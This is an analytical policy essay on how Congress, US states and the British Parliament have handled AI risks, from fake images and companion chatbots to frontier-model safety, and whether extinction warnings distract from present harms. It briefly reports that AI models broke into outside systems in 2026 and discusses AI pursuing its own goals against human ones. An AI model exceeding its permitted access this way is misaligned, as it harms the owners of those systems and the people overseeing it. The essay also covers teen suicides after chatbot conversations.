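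The platforms' duties took effect a year after the signing. The FTC (2026) announced a website where victims can report platforms that ignore valid requests, which closely matches what McCubbins and Schwartz call a fire alarm. The agency also sent warning letters to several platforms, according to The National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026). Estimates of how common fake images are play no part in Chow's account of how the bill passed, but the complaints should now make the harm easier to count.

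### Bereaved parents and chatbots

Parents played a similar part in laws on companion chatbots, which people use as friends or partners. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI. Garcia sued the company and spoke in support of SB 243, a bill by California State Senator Steve Padilla. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025. Among other things, the law requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

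In September 2025, days after California's legislature passed SB 243, Garcia and Matthew Raine testified at a US Senate subcommittee hearing. Raine's 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after long exchanges with ChatGPT. The family is suing OpenAI, which denies responsibility. In October, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to keep minors off companion chatbots.

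A parent's testimony gives legislators a reason to act before anyone knows how often chatbots contribute to deaths, which testimony cannot establish. Even in a single case, the cause may be hard to prove. SB 243 will provide a small part of the missing data, since from July 2027 operators must report each year how many times they directed users to crisis services.

### The warnings of September 2026

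The alarm about advanced AI began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build systems that improve themselves. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to slow the pace at which they make models more capable. Both warnings came after the companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

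Dozens of members of Congress were soon promoting proposals, according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times. On a single Wednesday, Representative Ro Khanna called for a new federal agency like those for nuclear energy and aircraft, Representative Anna Paulina Luna proposed a special session of Congress, and Senator Chris Van Hollen called for urgent talks with China. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban AI that is smarter than any human, invited colleagues to a private briefing. Cruz and Klobuchar, the pair behind the TAKE IT DOWN Act, hoped to advance a bill Klobuchar was writing on nuclear and biological threats.

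Coxon's resignation only partly fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden, it pointed to future harm, and the public heard about it when Congress did. But it injured nobody, and the harm Coxon warned of would not be confined to a particular place or community. The resignation seems to have worked by changing how people understood the earlier break-ins, which fits the finding that policy windows open after several experiences rather than one.

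Coxon's credibility was also harder to judge than Berry's or Mani's. The girls could show that the images existed, but nobody could check a forecast about systems that companies had not yet built. Coxon had given up a job, which by the reasoning in Bawn's article should make the warning more believable. But Cruz and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that give to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was personal. Coxon's reasons for leaving do not determine whether the warning was right.

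AI companies saw an opportunity too. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote, "The AI policy window is open, for now. We intend to use it." AI companies have spent millions of dollars on lobbyists, advertising and events. OpenAI and others have welcomed oversight in public while sometimes warning in private against rules they consider too burdensome. Signé cites Khanal and colleagues, who argued in a 2025 article that the biggest technology companies are "super policy entrepreneurs" because they can promote one problem over another, offer their own products as solutions and pay for research and lobbying. However, Anthropic often favours stricter rules than its competitors, and the industry's political groups have sometimes cancelled out each other's efforts.

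When Congress returned on 14 September, the House had four legislative days left before members went home to campaign for the November elections. Speaker Mike Johnson argued that an emergency session to regulate AI would lose the race with China. President Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Democrats disagreed among themselves. Sanders wanted a pause in the development of advanced systems, while others wanted safety reviews or reports of dangerous incidents. In the Senate, a bipartisan bill on testing for catastrophic dangers had no published text. By contrast, the Senate had already passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act twice when Melania Trump began to campaign for it.

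Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, joined 106 colleagues in asking Johnson to cancel the recess and vote on AI safeguards. Liccardo argued that Congress was repeating the mistake it made with social media by waiting for documented harm. Members left without passing a law. That month the heads of several leading companies signed an accord with Trump that relies mainly on voluntary measures such as internal and external safety audits. Such an accord needs no committee or floor vote, so it could move faster than a bill.

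### Polls and the midterm elections

Public opinion also drew attention to the subject. In a September poll by the Associated Press (AP) and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). In the November midterms Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, enough to control both chambers from January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

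Legislators cannot tell from these figures which AI risk to put first. Someone worried about losing a job, a higher electricity bill or human extinction could give the same answer to either question. An earlier study by Schiff, *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, suggests that the kind of worry matters. It compared the public's messages about AI with those of federal policymakers over time. Public attention tended to lead policymakers' attention, but only when the public was discussing AI's economic side, not its ethics. If that still holds, voters' worries about jobs and electricity may reach Congress more readily than their worries about catastrophe. However, the study came out in 2024, before most of the present alarm.

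### One draft, eleven bills

The most developed AI proposal in the House was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. It covered research funding, cybersecurity, school curricula, worker training and safety rules for the largest models. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan split it into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject.

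The split let the easier parts move without waiting for the disputed ones. In July the House Science Committee approved the bills referred to it. Saxena first writes that it approved all 11, but later counts only those within its jurisdiction. The safety rules went to the Energy and Commerce Committee as the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. The act would require developers of frontier models to publish safety information, report incidents and accept outside review. By mid-September it had not had a hearing, though Obernolte hoped for one in November, and none of the approved bills had reached the House floor.

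The sponsors therefore sped up the less controversial subjects but left the rules on severe risks to advance alone. A member who wanted the research money no longer had to accept the safety rules to get it. Obernolte planned to rejoin the pieces for a floor vote in December, which would have restored some of the sponsors' bargaining power.

Preemption was the hardest part to agree on. The June draft would have put a three-year ban, which Congress could extend, on state laws about how developers build AI models. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to displace only weaker state laws. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes.

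On 4 December AP reported that Congress still had no clear consensus on the core ideas for a law, or on whether a federal law should displace state ones. Bills that have not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce them, but July's committee votes will not carry over. The new committee chairs will be Democrats, so Trahan's version is the likelier starting point in the House.

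### The dispute over a select committee

Some members want to avoid this division of work by setting up a select committee, which a chamber creates for a particular subject. Representatives Ted Lieu and Bill Foster discussed one with House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries around the time of Coxon's resignation. Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, declined in October to rule it out. In November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues.

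In the Senate, the question became part of the contest for Democratic leader. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado withheld an endorsement and wrote to both candidates, Chuck Schumer and Van Hollen, asking for a plan to regulate AI from the first day. In the letter (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026), he suggested a select committee that would "complement" the existing ones and keep constant attention on AI. Van Hollen supported a joint committee, with members from both chambers. Schumer won on 1 December without taking a position.

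In an AP story carried by the Florida station WFTV, Cruz said that taking AI away from the Commerce Committee and other committees "makes no sense". He pointed to bipartisan talks under way on catastrophic risk. Senator Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first. Sanders, who expects to chair another committee, did not endorse the plan.

Much depends on whether the new committee could write bills. If it could only hold hearings, it would not threaten the other chairs, but an AI bill would still need their approval. If it could write and report bills, sponsors might not need to divide a draft among eight committees, but the existing chairs would lose work they want to keep. Congress's record with special bodies on AI is poor. Schumer's bipartisan working group published a report in 2024 that recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on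 AI development and safeguards, and Hickenlooper said too little had followed. But the group had no power to send a bill to the floor, so its failure is weaker evidence against a committee with that power.

A select committee would also have to divide its hearings among different risks. Hickenlooper's letter mentions entry-level jobs, energy bills, farmers' water, concentrated wealth and a possible catastrophe. The worries voters already feel could still come first.

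### Chip exports and the defence bill

Limits on selling advanced AI chips to China moved faster, through the annual defence bill. Members had several bills ready, including the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, whose updated version would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. On 29 October The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a woman close to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board.

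Lau and colleagues report that Huang's return added momentum to a bipartisan effort to put chip restrictions into the defence bill. Johnson and Jeffries supported adding them, and by the start of December lawmakers were circulating revised text. In September Johnson had cited the race with China as a reason not to rush into regulating AI developers. The same rivalry was an argument for new chip restrictions, and the defence bill gave their supporters a way to get a vote without separate floor time.

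## What legislatures have attended to, and whether one worry crowds out another

Until 2026, American state committees that studied AI wrote a lot about bias and false information but nothing about systems that pursue their own goals. Some critics nevertheless believe that talk of catastrophe has drawn attention away from harms people already suffer.

### What state committees worried about

*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 American states had formed a committee, task force or working group on AI, and that 18 of them had published a report. The study recorded every risk mentioned in the 18 reports and compared the results with the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 700 risks that other researchers had compiled from 65 documents. Even a brief mention counted if the committee presented the matter as a danger. For example, a warning that personal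 data could leak counted, but a statement that data privacy is important did not.

| Risk | State reports that mention it (of 18) | Share of research documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 11 | 63% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 9 | 17% |
| Lack of transparency | 9 | 33% |
| False or misleading information | 8 | 37% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3 | 57% |
| Environmental harm | 3 | 38% |
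| AI with dangerous capabilities | 2 | 25% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 1 | 33% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 0 | 48% |

The state counts come from converting the published percentages back into numbers of reports. The 13% in the paper's text for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm is an error, because no whole number of 18 reports comes to 13% (two would be 11% and three would be 17%). The paper's full list of results has 16%, which fits three reports because the researchers seem to have rounded most figures down.

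Chance does not explain why none of the 18 committees raised the subject. If each had had a 48% chance of raising it, all 18 would have left it out about once in 130,000 times. But Migineishvili and colleagues admit that their comparison is lopsided, because the catalogue draws on documents written to classify AI risks, while a state report may hardly discuss risk at all. The reports also ran from 5 to 100 pages, and the shortest could name only a few dangers.

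The committees' assignments probably matter more than their length. Eleven gave economic growth as a reason for their work, and ten wanted to improve government services. Wisconsin's task force was about the workforce, so its members had little reason to discuss a system that resists its operators. Industry was also well represented. In New Jersey, 19 of the committee's 35 outside contributors came from companies and three from civic groups.

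The table only partly supports the conclusion that state committees prefer measurable risks to speculative ones. Only three committees mentioned environmental harm, although the electricity that data centres use is easier to measure than almost any other effect of AI. Half of all the committees mentioned a lack of transparency, which is hard to express as a number of victims.

The committees also discussed AI's benefits to their states more fully than its risks. Migineishvili and colleagues scored each report from 0 to 2 on how fully it discussed the benefits and the risks in each of nine areas. For government services, benefits scored 30 of a possible 36 points and risks scored 21. For agriculture, no committee mentioned a risk. Many of the recommendations were for more study or another committee, and Vermont's task force advised against new AI regulations for the time being. If anything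 led the committees to give risks less attention, it was more likely the hope of economic gain than concern about another risk.

These reports are an imperfect record of legislative attention. Governors set up some of the committees, so their work took no time from a legislature. The study leaves out states that had no committee or had published nothing. It did not include interviews with members, so it cannot show what they thought privately. Nearly all the reports date from 2023 to early 2025. A committee writing today would have more reason to mention loss of control, because companies disclosed break-ins by AI systems in July 2026.

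### What the states passed

State legislatures had passed one AI law in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024, according to figures that Migineishvili and colleagues cite. The total does not separate laws on fake images from laws on hiring software or frontier models, so it shows that interest in AI grew but not which risks received more attention.

A count of enacted laws can miss much of a legislature's work. In 2024 both chambers of California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, which took committee and floor time just as an enacted bill would. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it but signed several bills on deepfakes, which are fake images, video or audio of real people. A count of that year's laws would therefore include the work on deepfakes but leave out the work on catastrophic risk. By June 2026 California, New York and Illinois all had safety laws for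 frontier models.

### What Congress enacted

A similar pattern appears in federal law. Narayanan and Rathinam (2025), in *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, examined 147 AI-related enactments from January 2020 to March 2025. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory maintains AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies.

More than half of the 147 entries came from annual defence bills. An entry may be a single section of a much longer act, so the total overstates how often Congress took up AI as a subject. The total also includes measures that barely concern AI, such as one that allows the defence secretary to pay for teaching school cadets a dozen named subjects, including AI.

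Congress mostly used these provisions to learn about AI and encourage its use. It ordered studies and assessments, paid for research and training, brought officials and companies together, and told agencies to write further guidance. It rarely set requirements that an AI system had to meet. Narayanan and Rathinam suggest that Congress may have been more interested in AI's potential than in its drawbacks.

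They use "risk" for a property of a system, such as bias or poor security, and "harm" for a consequence in the world. About twice as many enactments address risks as address harms. That ratio does not show whether Congress favoured speculative dangers, since a biased hiring tool already in use would count as a risk.

The examples include both measurable and speculative risks. Congress ordered research on detecting manipulated media and a study of how people exploit the personal data of service members and their families. It also asked for a review of ways to protect against biological attacks that use AI, and set up a centre for AI security within the National Security Agency. In nearly all these cases, Congress asked officials to find something out or write guidance. The collection ends two months before the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which put duties on platforms for a harm with known victims. Developers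 of frontier models had no comparable federal duties by early December 2026.

### A British committee asks for a change of emphasis

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government held an international AI Safety Summit that focused mainly on the gravest risks. Three months later the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, Parliament's unelected upper chamber, criticised ministers in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) for having "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". The committee had heard from 41 expert witnesses and was considering roughly the next three years.

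Its members wanted "a more deliberate focus on near-term risks". They asked for faster action on cyberattacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse material and disinformation, and for better safeguards against discrimination and misuse of personal data. They called wider concerns about existential risk, meaning a global threat to human life, "exaggerated" and wrote that those concerns must not distract policymakers.

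The committee also asked for more work on large disasters, though people who want catastrophe off the agenda could quote that passage. It used "catastrophic" for an event with more than 1,000 deaths in the UK and tens of billions in financial damage. It thought such an event unlikely within three years but could not rule one out, and it was troubled that there were no agreed warning signs. It recommended compulsory safety tests for the riskiest models because relying on voluntary promises from a few firms "would be naïve". Those tests would also help against some of the events that people fear could lead to extinction, which the committee had rejected as a priority.

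The committee wanted to move attention from one risk to another, but much of its complaint was that ministers were neglecting commercial opportunities. It asked for more computing power, skills and support for university spin-off companies.

The Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, almost ten months after its publication, according to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). Baroness Stowell of Beeston, who had chaired the inquiry, moved that the House "takes note" of it, a motion that gives members time to speak but does not oblige ministers to act.

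Britain still had no general AI law by mid-2026. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a forum post by a technology founder, the government's AI bill had stalled even though a three-person campaign team had persuaded more than 100 parliamentarians to back AI safety measures. The government acted faster after people used the chatbot Grok to make fake intimate images on the social network X, extending the Online Safety Act, an existing law on internet platforms, to cover AI chatbots. Ministers could add to that act without settling what a general AI law should contain.

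The Lords committee got part of the change it had asked for, though there is little sign that its report caused it. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, has since complained that British policy focuses too narrowly on AI growth, the trade news site DIGIT reports. By that account, ministers shifted attention away from catastrophic risks, but not all of it went to present harms.

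### The claim that extinction talk distracts

Crowding out occurs when one risk loses attention because another receives more. To detect it, a researcher has to estimate how much attention the first risk would have received otherwise.

Suppose a committee held eight hearings on present AI harms and two on catastrophe last year, and holds ten on each this year. The share of its AI hearings on present harms has fallen from 80% to 50%, but their number has risen. Whether catastrophe crowded out present harms depends on how many hearings the chair would have held on present harms had nobody raised catastrophe, which the calendar alone cannot show. If the chair would have held 14, four were lost. If the chair would have held eight, the attention to catastrophe may have led to two extra hearings on present harms.

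Some critics of extinction warnings believe that the warnings take a lot of attention away from present harms. In a 2023 editorial, the journal Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, takes the extinction question seriously and notes that it had reached the White House and Downing Street. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru sees the extinction story as a diversion by people who are investing in AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible.

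The critics combine several mechanisms. Warnings about all-powerful systems may attract investors by making the product seem extraordinary. Executives may gain influence by seeming to be the only people who understand the danger. Politicians may prefer to write rules for future systems because those rules don't yet restrict anyone. Each of these could happen without the public becoming less worried about bias or fake images.

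News coverage gives little support to the claim that existential risks crowd out other worries about AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from 16,312 English-language articles, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Broad societal risks ranked first of six categories, followed by legal and rights-related risks. Existential risks ranked fifth, ahead of environmental ones. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, so the sample may underrepresent subscription newspapers. It also does not show which articles legislators read.

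### What the headline experiments found

The most direct test of whether one worry crowds out another was done with ordinary people. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first and third included only Americans, and half the participants in the second were British.

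Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and the control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

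The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Their ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the 0.12 rise could easily be chance. Participants in the third experiment thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they saw.

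One result in the second experiment was consistent with the distraction claim. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and without it about three of 69 tests would come out as significant even if the headlines had no effect.

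The third experiment was larger, and in it the same rating was 0.11 points higher among people who had read about extinction, a difference that chance could easily explain. By calculation from the published figures, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A fall as large as the one in the second experiment therefore looks unlikely, though a small one is still possible. The third experiment was not an exact repeat of the second, because its participants were all American and rated every statement, while those in the second rated one statement from each category.

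Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction, though their title is firmer than that finding. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. A commentator in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* went further, writing that Hoes had checked the distraction claim and that it "simply is not true". The experiments support only the narrower claim that reading a few headlines about extinction does not reliably make people less worried about present harms a few minutes later.

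### Which worries make people act

Concern is only one step towards political pressure. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial that Social Change Lab, a British research organisation, ran with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about different AI harms, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. On the resulting index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and damage to relationships 38. Human extinction came last with 14. These scores are not the percentages of readers who took action. By the end, over a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

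The trial suggests that a legislator will hear from more constituents about a data centre than about extinction. If so, talk of extinction is unlikely to mobilise enough voters to draw legislators' attention away from present harms. Trippenbach and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that campaigners should talk to the public about nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, to win regulation that also covers the larger dangers.

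The trial compared the power of different messages but did not measure whether one message weakened the response to another, so it did not test for crowding out. Its timing also affected the results. The researchers noticed that anger about child safety surged in participants' written answers during the week when the scandal over Grok's fake images was at its height. Extinction might have scored higher in a similar trial run after the July 2026 break-ins and the September warnings.

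### The argument taken apart

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the distraction argument from newspaper interviews, editorials and blog posts. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The second is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms. The conclusion, that it does distract from them, follows if both premises are true.

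For each supposed effect of talk about existential risk, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI, for example, grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion in 2023. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have increased both the investment and the fear. They also doubt that executives needed to warn of extinction to gain influence, because the tobacco and energy industries dominated policy debates while playing down the dangers of their products.

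On legislation, they cite Newsom's signatures and veto in California, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. They conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", because attention to present harms held steady or grew while people also discussed extinction. They concede that some distraction is possible. For example, a regulator worried about bias might focus on cleaning training data, which might do little against an existential threat.

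The paper's argument is strongest on causes. It is weaker on attention, because concern about present harms may have grown, yet might have grown faster without the attention to speculative risks. The California example is weaker still, because Newsom vetoed the bill after legislators had spent time on it. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development. His affiliation does not make the reasoning wrong, and the paper sets out each step clearly enough for critics to challenge it.

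### What could settle the question of floor time

A survey respondent can rate every risk ten out of ten, and worrying about extinction does not use up their capacity to worry about bias. Floor time is limited, however, so a day used for one bill is unavailable for others. Hoes and Gilardi included some ranking questions in their first two experiments, which come closer to a forced choice, but their main test relies on separate ratings. Unlike legislators, their participants also had no lobbyists to answer, no party leaders and no committee jurisdiction to defend.

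Researchers could study legislatures somewhat more directly by adapting Schiff and Schiff's email experiment. They could send warnings about AI catastrophe to a random half of state legislative offices, then invite every office to a briefing on fake images or hiring software. Lower attendance among the warned offices would be evidence that the warnings distracted legislators. But staff can attend a briefing without delaying a bill, so the study would still not measure floor time.

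Legislative calendars would be better evidence of crowding out. A researcher could sort a legislature's AI hearings, committee votes and floor debates by the risk they addressed, and see whether work on present harms fell as work on catastrophic risks rose. Any crowding out should be weakest at the hearing stage, where committees work in parallel, and strongest on the floor. It should also be stronger in states whose legislatures meet for only a few months.

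A researcher would still need to estimate what would have happened otherwise. The earlier committee went from eight hearings on present harms to ten after taking up catastrophe. If similar committees that never took it up went from eight to 14, the earlier committee may have held four fewer hearings on present harms than it otherwise would have. Similar committees are hard to find, though. A legislature that takes up a frontier bill probably has members who care about AI and would have held more hearings on every AI subject anyway, which could hide a real loss.

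Sudden events help researchers test whether one worry crowds out another. Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 increased interest in catastrophic AI risks for reasons that had little to do with chatbots or hiring software. Researchers could check how many of the hearings and votes on present harms already scheduled for that autumn were postponed or dropped. The House had few days left before the midterm elections, so it should be easy to see whether work on catastrophic risks replaced them, but such a short period would give only a handful of cases.

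Such a study should also include subjects other than AI. A commerce committee that adds a hearing on frontier models might drop one on airline fees and keep its work on fake images unchanged. Attention to catastrophic risk would then have displaced work on airline fees, but not on other AI harms. Interviews with chairs and their staff could help explain individual decisions, although Migineishvili and colleagues avoided interviews because state officials are hard to recruit. Researchers could check what interviewees remembered against dated drafts and hearing notices.

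## The case for putting present harms first

Even if worry about catastrophe doesn't draw attention away from present harms, a committee chair with one free hearing slot must choose a subject. People who would choose fake images or hiring software usually offer some mix of four reasons. First, AI has already hurt people, and they have a claim on lawmakers that possible future victims lack. Second, when legislators can count harms, they can notice a bad law and correct it. Third, rules for present harms build the agencies and expertise that larger dangers will need. Fourth, AI companies gain when debate moves to distant dangers, which is a reason to distrust the move. A legislator can accept any one of these reasons without the others, and they are not equally strong.

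### What lawmakers owe to people already hurt

In a 2023 article for Scientific American, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that the real threats from AI are wrongful arrests, growing surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. They describe AI's potential to wipe out humanity as imagined.

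Present harms can also be very large. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* cites a 2024 investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who reported that Israel's military used an AI tool called Lavender to list people to kill in Gaza and often bombed them at home with their families. By that account, the software did what its operators wanted, so better methods of keeping AI under human control would not have helped the victims.

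People whom AI has already harmed can ask for a remedy, while the possible victims of a future catastrophe may never be harmed. But laws mostly affect what happens after they pass. The TAKE IT DOWN Act helps people whose images are still online, but its criminal penalties cannot apply to anyone who published an image before it passed, and most of the people it will protect have not been targeted yet. A law on fake images and a law on frontier models therefore both serve mainly future victims, though legislators can be nearly certain that fake images will keep harming people. Anyone who relies on this difference in probability also has to consider how many people each danger could hurt.

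The possible victims of a catastrophe may also be people alive today. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, a sceptical article, reports Jacob Coxon's warning that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance above 10% within ten years, and the Nobel prizewinner Geoffrey Hinton called that figure "not unreasonable". People dispute how reliable such estimates are, but if they are even roughly right, the possible victims include every legislator's current constituents.

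The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects transformative AI soon, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that even a crisis 25 or 50 years away would fall on people now living or on their children. It compares neglecting such a crisis to earlier generations' overuse of antibiotics, which left doctors with bacteria that almost no drug can kill. Because distant dangers are harder to foresee and prevent, the group accepts that legislators should give them less weight, but not zero weight.

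Present victims' claim on legislators' attention seems strongest where a law offers a remedy, such as taking down an image or compensating someone the police wrongly arrested. That claim is a weaker reason to rank one preventive law above another.

### Learning from a law that fails

Suppose a state receives 1,000 complaints about fake images in a year, passes a law, and receives 700 the next year. If the complaints are independent of one another, chance alone would usually move the total by only a few dozen, so something has probably changed. Now suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a different law cuts the chance to 0.5%. Ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% likely without that law and about 95% likely with it, so legislators would learn almost nothing from such a decade about whether the law worked.

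*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives an example of useful feedback. Epic, a maker of hospital records software, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so in testing it had relied on information it would not have when a warning would be useful. Researchers could find the failure because they could compare the tool's alarms with the patients who actually had sepsis.

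Narayanan and Kapoor also cite the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices to which automated trading may have contributed. Regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices fall too fast. Diagnosing and fixing problems after they occur works when people can recover from the first failure, but the AI Futures Project worries that the largest AI risk may allow only one attempt.

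Even when a harm can be counted, noticing a failure is easier than fixing it. Few employers published audits under New York City's hiring law, and enforcement was still weak two years later. Counts can also mislead. The FTC's new website for victims makes complaining easier, so complaints about fake images could rise while the harm falls.

A more serious objection is that legislators will focus on whatever is easy to count. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, illustrate this with bias in language models. Hostile statements about a group are easy to count, and developers can fairly easily train a model not to make them, but the model will still associate different groups with different traits in subtler ways. A law that required fewer hostile statements would probably meet its target without addressing the subtler bias.

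Vivid cases distort attention too. In *Death by AI*, the psychologist Paul Bloom describes how a driverless taxi killed a well-known San Francisco cat, and the story reached the front page of The New York Times. Bloom objects that people ask whether AI products ever cause deaths, when they should ask how the products compare with alternatives such as human drivers. A count of deaths caused by driverless cars is nearly useless to a legislator without the death rate for ordinary cars.

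Many present harms could be counted but, in practice, are not. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds ample documentation of people using AI for fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, but limited systematic data on how common and how severe these harms are. Without such data, legislators get little more feedback from a law on a present harm than from a law on a speculative one. The argument from feedback therefore supports funding data collection as well as passing laws.

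### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case that ordinary policy prepares a society for larger dangers. They use "normal technology" to mean a technology like electricity or the internet, which can transform a society but remains a tool that people can and should control. They added in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

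Some people who favour putting present harms first expect AI's largest effects to take decades, because companies have to turn new methods into products and organisations then have to rearrange their work around them. Electric power didn't show up in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. If AI spreads in the same way, legislatures will have time to see harms emerge and respond to them.

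On this view, the most important dangers come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends. Narayanan and Kapoor list entrenched discrimination, heavy job losses in particular occupations, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press. They rank these above catastrophic misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. They call that risk speculative because further research could show that it is zero, not simply because few cases have been recorded. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements settled the matter. Nuclear war is different, they argue, because its likelihood depends on future events that no observation can settle now.

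The AI Futures Project replies that the distinction does not hold, because forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, and an unknown fact, such as a leader's secret plan, could settle that question too. The group adds that nobody has a precise model of how AI might erode social trust, yet Narayanan and Kapoor ask governments to take that risk seriously. The point about trust seems right. Several of the harms that *AI as Normal Technology* ranks highest are hard to count, so it is a weaker argument for putting countable harms first than people sometimes suppose.

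### Preparing for dangers nobody can predict

Narayanan and Kapoor still want legislators to prepare for catastrophes by building resilience, which means acting beforehand to make harm less likely when a shock comes and to limit the damage when harm occurs. Many of the measures help whether or not AI stays controllable. These "no regret" policies include early warning systems, technical expertise in government, whistleblower protections and duties to report harmful incidents.

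They oppose most attempts at nonproliferation, or keeping powerful AI in few hands through measures such as licences, chip export controls or bans on models that anyone can download. They think the knowledge is already too widespread for this to work. Relying on a few companies' models also means that a flaw in one model can expose everyone.

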